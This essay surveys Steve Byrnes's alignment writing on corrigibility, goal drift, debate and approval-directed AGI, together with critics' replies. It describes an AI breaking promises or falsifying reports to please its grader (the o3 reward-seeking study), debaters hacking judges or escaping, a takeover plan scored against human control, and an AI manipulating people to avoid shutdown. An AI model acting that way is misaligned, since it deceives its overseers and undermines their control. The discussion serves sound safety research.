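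Byrnes agreed that most flaws could be corrected like this but doubted that all could, and he thought one of the exceptions would probably turn up given enough time. The commenter replied that an AI that lies about accepting a change is already outside the basin, and that a well-designed one would handle commands as a file-permission system does, obeying anyone with enough authority. This is true by definition of an AI inside the basin, but it doesn't explain what would keep an AI from leaving the basin as it learns.

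### Safeguards against drift

Byrnes compared a learning AI to a big, messy machine that gets a kick with every new fact or thought. He said that when the AI rethinks the ideas behind its main goals, the effect is more like hitting the machine with a sledgehammer. He considered several ways to keep the AI going in the same direction.

- **Foresight.** The AI could want to keep its goals and avoid whatever might change them. Byrnes thought this was the main source of other people's optimism, and that it wasn't enough, because nobody knows what they will think until they have thought it. He cared about reducing suffering and wanted to care about it ten years later, but even with full access to his own brain he could not guarantee this, except by learning nothing new. Avoiding nihilist books would only slow the drift.
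- **A monitor that never changes.** A fixed part of the AI could use a hand-written formula to block changes that reduce corrigibility. Alternatively, designers could save an early copy and wake it from time to time to inspect its successor, as if "Steve 2020" could undo changes in "Steve 2030".
- **A more orderly design.** If the AI's way of learning were simple enough to reason about, someone might prove that it preserves goals. Byrnes did not know how to do this.
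- **A different kind of AGI.** Designers could look for an approach in which goal drift doesn't arise or does little harm.

Byrnes thought a fixed monitor might work. But it would need a formula for corrigibility or a reliable judge of it, and he had avoided relying on a loss function because he lacked such a formula. A monitor that can't learn may also fail to understand the AI as it changes.

### Gillen's objection: tests that run out

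About five years later, Jeremy Gillen's essay *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* raised a related objection that doesn't involve counting dimensions. Many versions of the basin argument rely on designers to find an AI's faults with its help and then fix them. Gillen argues that designers will run out of faults they can see before they have fixed the ones that matter.

Gillen compares this to building a new type of cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. They will soon fix the leaks and the drag. After that, they can learn nothing more from the lake, and the ship's safety depends on how well they understand waves, rust and metal. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has run many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does.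 Its designers have no good theory of how training will affect its behaviour in those conditions. They can train away each fault they find, but this may only teach the AI to pass the test. Gillen accepts that every fix improves the odds a little, but he thinks the benefit soon levels off and this route is almost certain to fail.

One commenter asked why an AI couldn't notice problems as they began and report them. Gillen thought such changes would usually happen too quickly, since people tend to realize at once that they no longer endorse a habit. The commenter replied that people can take years to change a habit and often lose their religion in stages, with doubts along the way. Gillen agreed that this was a decent analogy and that catching the process early could sometimes work. In this analogy, though, the designers are like a pastor who hears each doubt and talks the believer out of it.

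Others argued that engineers routinely test for conditions they can't yet reach. They could take the ship out to sea for half an hour on a calm day and study the results before going further. They could leave a bolt in warm seawater for a month to see what ten years of rust would do to it. These tests work because engineers know how waves and heat affect a ship. Gillen objects that nobody knows enough about an AI's goals to design an equivalent test.

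A more optimistic reply was that a nearly aligned AI would take over more of the work as it became more capable, so the limits of its human designers would matter less. Gillen agreed that some flaws would correct themselves this way, but said these were never the important ones. He worried about flaws that the AI would still endorse after thinking them over, and the exception for Amazonian frogs fits that description. He and his critics therefore disagree mostly about how common such flaws would be, which neither side has measured.

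### Evidence from training

Byrnes's claim that training can change what it doesn't measure is easier to test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies "reward-seeking", a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve capability and included no safety training.

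They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish. In an early version of o3, the first copy broke its promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. In a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

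A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a user asking a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of data suggested that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Training scored only the model's outputs, but its reasons for producing them seem to have changed too, which supports Byrnes's point about loss functions. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main coding tests.

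The experiment doesn't test the basin, though. Nobody had made these models corrigible first, so they had no corrigibility to lose or restore. They also had no chance to notice the change in themselves and help reverse it, which is the mechanism Christiano relies on. Training may also have pushed them steadily towards pleasing the grader, whereas Shah took Byrnes's argument to be about small random changes. Shah had said in the thread that a network trained on an objective that doesn't encourage corrigibility would certainly not stay corrigible.

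A direct test would start with a model that was corrigible by some agreed measure, train it further on something else, and check whether it resisted any drift away from corrigibility or helped undo it. A search found no such experiments. The closest was *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which tested whether small simulated agents would accept a signal to shut down. Its proposed method has an agent estimate the reward it could get by ignoring the signal. The agent receives that amount whether it accepts or refuses, plus a bonus for accepting, so refusing never yields more reward. The tests took place after training, so they measured whether the agents had learned to accept shutdown, but not whether they would keep accepting it as they learned other things.

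## Goal drift, debate and approval in Byrnes's later work on brain-like AGI

Since 2020, Byrnes has worked mainly on brain-like AGI, which would keep learning for as long as it ran, so its designers could not put off the problem of goal drift. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announces Byrnes's revision of a series he first published in 2022, describes brain-like AGI as a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. Such a system learns a model of the world by predicting what it will observe, then uses the model to imagine how different plans would turn out and picks the one that seems best. What seems best depends on the rewards it has received, which come from a reward function, a piece of code that scores how things are going.

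Byrnes thinks people work this way too. In his view, the cortex learns from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate rewards, such as those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. He thinks all human desires, even the desire for justice, develop from these rewards. He points out that if the game-playing program MuZero had a reward function that always returned zero, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice.

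The programmers of a brain-like AGI could write any reward function they liked. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes calls this choice by far the most important opportunity to shape the AGI's motives. He expects the early training environment to matter much less, because the AGI would eventually leave the "childhood" its programmers had designed. It would then settle into whatever habits suited its reward function and the real world, much as people do when they grow up and move to a distant city.

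Byrnes distinguishes brain-like AGI from language models, which he says get their abilities overwhelmingly by imitating people. Imitation arguably makes them follow instructions in a common-sense way, but he thinks it also limits how far they can go beyond what people already know. A reinforcement learner looks for anything that earns reward, so it finds loopholes the same way it finds clever solutions. Researchers can now switch off a misbehaving agent, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent plans well enough to foresee being switched off and hide its intentions.

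Critics dispute several parts of this picture. Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, because they think evolution equipped it with specialised modules. A commenter on one of Byrnes's 2026 posts doubted the related claim that agents trained by methods such as IDA could never become superintelligent, since GPT-5.4 Pro had solved an open problem from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. That result counts against a strict limit on language models, but it is weaker evidence about imitation alone, because developers now also train these models by reinforcement. That reinforcement training also makes Byrnes's dividing line less sharp. Versions of o3 became more inclined to please their grader during training, a trait he associates with reinforcement learners.

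### Debaters that want to win

Byrnes returned to debate in comments on a 2021 conversation between Rohin Shah and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He considered two kinds of debater. The first tries to win by planning, having learned which lines of thought succeed. It would very likely think of breaking out of its computer and hacking the judge or its opponent, much as in Cohen's takeover scenario. The second doesn't plan like this, and Byrnes doubted that it could do anything "pivotal", meaning able to substantially reduce the danger from AGI.

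He soon called this a false dichotomy. A debater could also want to win *while following the spirit of the rules*. Such a debater would plan, but it would not count hacking the judge as a victory.

The remaining disagreement was about odds. Byrnes put the chance that a straightforward debate setup would produce destructive goals at more than 50%, and might have gone above 80% or 90% before he became unsure. He reasoned that the reward makes some aspect of winning attractive but leaves the AGI indifferent to taking over the world in itself. He compared this to people's indifference about whether the pebbles on a pavement lie an even number of centimetres apart, which they would care about only if it helped them get something they do care about. Taking over the world probably would help a debater get more of whatever it had learned to like about winning. Byrnes left open whether designers could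 greatly reduce the risk by adding features aimed at the debaters' motives.

Shah saw no reason to expect the destructive version, since people are very capable and don't usually try to win arguments by taking over the world. He could imagine debaters surpassing every person at alignment research before they searched that widely for ways to win. Another commenter objected that people already plan in this limited way and have not managed the feats Shah imagined. Shah agreed that one person's reasoning would not be enough, but he thought AI could do more with the same style of reasoning. Still, he put the chance of disaster in his own scenario at perhaps 30%, thought 50% was also plausible, and concluded that he and Byrnes didn't disagree much.

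*Notes on technical alignment* briefly discusses debate in an imagined argument between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist says the old objection assumed ruthless debaters, whereas an AGI that was helpful but inclined to flatter people would not want to escape. The pessimist replies that an AGI that wants a person to feel helped doesn't want to win a debate, so the method fails for a different reason. In the 2020 image, this AGI would be an engine with no thrust. Neither the optimist nor the pessimist mentions a debater that wants to win within the spirit of the rules, which is the kind the proposal needs.

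Byrnes's verdict on that exchange doesn't mention debate, and the plan he favours in the notes doesn't include it. But elsewhere in the notes he gives a reason to distrust any judge of an AGI's advice about alignment. Experts in the field constantly disagree, so some must already believe in plans that would not work.

### Wanting people to remain in control

Byrnes worried about goal drift before he wrote about the three images. *On unfixably unsafe AGI architectures*, a post he linked in the 2020 thread, uses it as the main example of a problem that might have no solution within a given approach to AGI. An AGI might begin with a concept such as "doing what the human overseer would want". The concept would change as the AGI learned about people and the world, and might eventually stop producing safe behaviour. A proposed remedy could appear to work only because the AGI hadn't yet learned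 or reflected enough for the problem to show. Copying the brain would not automatically help, since people's goals aren't stable either.

Byrnes argued that nobody could rule out the problem being unsolvable, though he did not claim that it was. He feared that even a series of worsening accidents might not stop people from trying to fix an unfixable design, because some would see a repaired AGI as the only way to control the AGIs that had already escaped. One commenter hoped that accidents would lead to a ban like those on human cloning and biological weapons. Byrnes answered that as many as eight countries may have secret biological weapons programmes, and that far more people would be able to experiment with AGI.

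In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Byrnes proposed a way to keep an AGI correctable. He used "corrigibility" in MIRI's narrower sense, which is mainly about accepting shutdown and changes to one's goals. Researchers had tried to get this from an AI with purely *consequentialist* preferences, which concern only the state of the world after a plan is finished. Byrnes thought this might be impossible, because being able to turn off an AI whenever we want is not a fact about the distant future.

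Byrnes used a restaurant customer to show that preferences about something other than the final outcome can be perfectly coherent. The customer repeatedly pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back. This wastes money if the customer only cares which pizza they end up with, but it makes sense if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth.

In Byrnes's sketch of a corrigible AI that wants paperclips, the AI gives every plan two scores, one for how well it fits the idea that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and one for how well it fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control". The AI combines the scores and picks a plan that does well on both. The word "remain" matters because an AI could make sure that people *end up* in control by disempowering them now and restoring their power much later.

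The AI's choice also depends on how it combines the scores. Suppose a cautious plan scores 6 for paperclips and 9 for human control, while a takeover scores 10 and 1. With equal weights, the cautious plan wins by 7.5 to 5.5. But if the paperclip score has no upper limit and the takeover scores 1,000 for paperclips, the takeover wins by 500.5 to 7.5. Byrnes allowed for a rule more complicated than a weighted average, and this example suggests that the AI would need one, such as a minimum score for human control.

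Byrnes argued that the AI would not choose to become incorrigible, because a plan to do so would score badly on human control. He admitted that this argument didn't cover an AI that changes itself by accident, which is the kind of drift he had described in 2020. He also considered it an open question how the AI would learn the concept of human control and what it should do in strange situations where the concept breaks down.

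Another difficulty, raised by a commenter, is that an AI that merely prefers to shut down exactly when the off-switch is pressed can satisfy that preference by manipulating people into not pressing it. People want an AI that would shut down if they chose to press the switch, whether or not they actually do. Byrnes suggested having the AI rank entire possible histories of the world and mark down any in which it manipulates people. The commenter thought this might produce corrigibility but would be awkward to define, because each history would have to include the AI's own reasoning about which history to choose.

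### Alex and the imagined Hugh

In March 2026, Byrnes tried to rescue another of Christiano's ideas. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* separates the approval-directed agent, which does only what its overseer would approve of, from IDA, the training method that was supposed to produce it. Byrnes writes that he is, and has "always been", a sceptic of IDA. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 post, in which he said he was withholding judgment on debate, IDA and related proposals. He already doubted the basin argument by then, but his 2026 objection is that IDA would never produce an AI powerful enough to matter much, which he didn't mention in the 2020 post.

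To explain what he hopes to keep, Byrnes uses an argument from the AI safety researcher Abram Demski about agents that corrupt the measure of their success instead of succeeding.

1. An agent that maximises the output of a utility function may edit the function so that it gives a higher number.
2. If the agent judges plans by the function it has *now*, it has no reason to do this, because the current function gives the plan a low score.
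3. An agent that maximises a person's approval may deceive or brainwash that person.
4. If the agent judges plans by what the person would think of them *now*, brainwashing gets a low score as well.

Byrnes thinks that human pride already works like the fourth step. Suppose Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. But as soon as Alex considers this plan, he imagines how appalled Hugh would be by it. The plan then feels bad to Alex, so he drops it, even if he is sure he would never be caught.

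Byrnes attributes this to *Approval Reward*, his name for a proposed innate drive that makes people enjoy the approval of those they admire. The drive also responds to imagined approval, so Alex can feel proud of his honesty when nobody is watching. The admired person can even be Jesus or a cartoon character. Other desires may outweigh the drive, and Alex might still go ahead with the trick. Byrnes only needs the mechanism to work sometimes, because that shows it is compatible with powerful general intelligence. In a brain-like AGI, the AGI would take Alex's place and the overseer would take Hugh's, and honesty might become a broader set of virtues resembling Christiano's corrigibility.

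The first of two problems that Byrnes doesn't know how to solve is that no real overseer could inspect all the AGI's plans. A person going about their day considers several plans a second, and a useful amount of AGI work might involve billions or trillions of them, expressed in concepts that people can't read. The AGI would therefore need a learned stand-in for the overseer, which might drift from the real one. This can happen to Alex too, since he responds to what he *believes* Hugh values.

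Second, a faithful stand-in would know only what the overseer knows. Byrnes imagines an AGI working on nanotechnology that wonders about "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The overseer has no idea what this means, so the stand-in can't judge whether it is a good plan. One commenter suggested rewarding the AGI for explanations that the stand-in can understand, and having the stand-in reject ideas that make no sense to it. This could work for ideas that the AGI can build up from familiar ones, but it would rule out all others.

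Another commenter objected that if imagined approval diverges from what is actually good, "there is no feedback loop to correct it". Byrnes replied that the post contained no plan for aligning AGI, and that he studies people as the Wright brothers studied soaring birds, to learn principles rather than copy every detail. This is a fair account of his purpose, but it doesn't answer the objection. The objection also matters for Christiano's basin, where the AI is supposed to improve by seeking correction from its real overseer. An AI satisfied with an imagined overseer's approval might never seek that correction.

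### Advice and manipulation

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026), Byrnes discusses how an AGI that respects people's wishes can still get its way by changing those wishes. His AGI would have Approval Reward and a second social drive, "Sympathy Reward", which makes it pleasant to think that others are happy. On its own, Sympathy Reward might lead the AGI to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward should restrain it by making it respect social norms, but Byrnes worries that the AGI might gradually shift the norms until people accepted the drips.

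To rule this out, Byrnes looked for a definition that separates manipulation from good advice. In everyday thinking, if Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the press was Bob's doing. By the same thinking, a corrigible AI lets important events result from the overseer's will instead of its own. Byrnes argues that this treats a person's will as if it had no cause, when every decision has causes in the person's biology and surroundings.

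The technical substitutes Byrnes reviewed did not solve the problem. In 2024, Max Harms had suggested, as a stopgap, penalising an AI for changing people's values at all. Byrnes objected that even telling someone a plain fact can change what they want. Another option is an AI that gives people information but doesn't care what they end up wanting. He thinks such an AI would be a bad teacher, because explaining something new requires trying to make the other person understand it, and what people believe affects what they want.

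This makes one of his worries from 2020 more specific. He imagined then that drift might damage an AI's understanding of what it means for people to want something. Now he argues that an AI could lose that concept by learning the truth, because the better it could predict its overseer, the less sense it would make to think of the overseer as deciding freely. Shah had expected agents to get better at keeping their goals stable as they became more intelligent, but if Byrnes is right, corrigibility could be an exception. His argument isn't conclusive, though, since many people believe that every choice has causes and still object to brainwashing.

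### The value drift dilemma

By July 2026, Byrnes had also come to doubt the approach that relies on Hugh. In *Notes on technical alignment*, he points out that the rewards Hugh gives an AGI might not always involve honesty, but would always involve Hugh expressing approval. The AGI would therefore probably learn to *seem* honest, which Byrnes thinks is easier than learning to be honest.

Byrnes now prefers to start by giving an AGI an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. The AGI would come to admire others who share these drives, and Approval Reward would then make it proud of being truthful and clear. Byrnes believes his own scrupulous honesty developed this way. His favourite plan is to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" that works out how the world can survive superintelligence and tells people what it finds. He says he hates this plan and expects it to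 fail, but the others he can think of seem even worse to him. The plan is close to an alternative to debate that he wondered about in 2020, an AGI that simply works out the right answer and explains it.

In the notes, Byrnes concludes that aiming for corrigibility in Christiano's sense seems "strictly worse and harder" than aiming for truth-seeking. The pessimist argues that an AGI that wants immediate approval will flatter people, and one that wants their eventual approval will brainwash them. One that takes pride in being helpful will still flatter them, since most people don't think it helpful to keep pressing an unwelcome point. When the optimist brings up the basin of attraction, the pessimist calls it "wishful thinking", a phrase Byrnes doesn't repeat in his own verdict, and doesn't see how it applies to brain-like AGI.

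A truth-seeking AGI's values could still drift, and Byrnes calls this problem a "value drift dilemma". If designers don't lock in some of the AGI's values, such as the belief that torture is bad, they can't predict what it will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. Locking them in prevents moral growth and makes the AGI brittle, so those same changes might break it.

Designers face a similar choice in training. They can keep teaching the AGI from labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, but new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If they stop, the old lessons will change meaning as the AGI's ideas change, as happened to the AI in Byrnes's 2020 story that became devoted to its overseer's friend.

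Byrnes writes that he kept rejecting one approach over one side of a dilemma, then rejecting its replacement over the other. He now leans towards leaving values open and continuing to teach, partly because human societies already live this way. He would trust the AGI to use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it. This is a considerable change from 2020, when he thought other people relied too much on foresight.

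In the notes, Byrnes defends foresight by contrasting an AGI with human culture, which drifts because nobody is in charge of it. A single superintelligence could notice that its actions were slowly changing people's norms, and stop. This argument addresses drift in a culture better than drift in one mind, which is what worried him in 2020. He acknowledges in the notes that careful armchair philosophy alone could severely shift an AGI's basic concepts.
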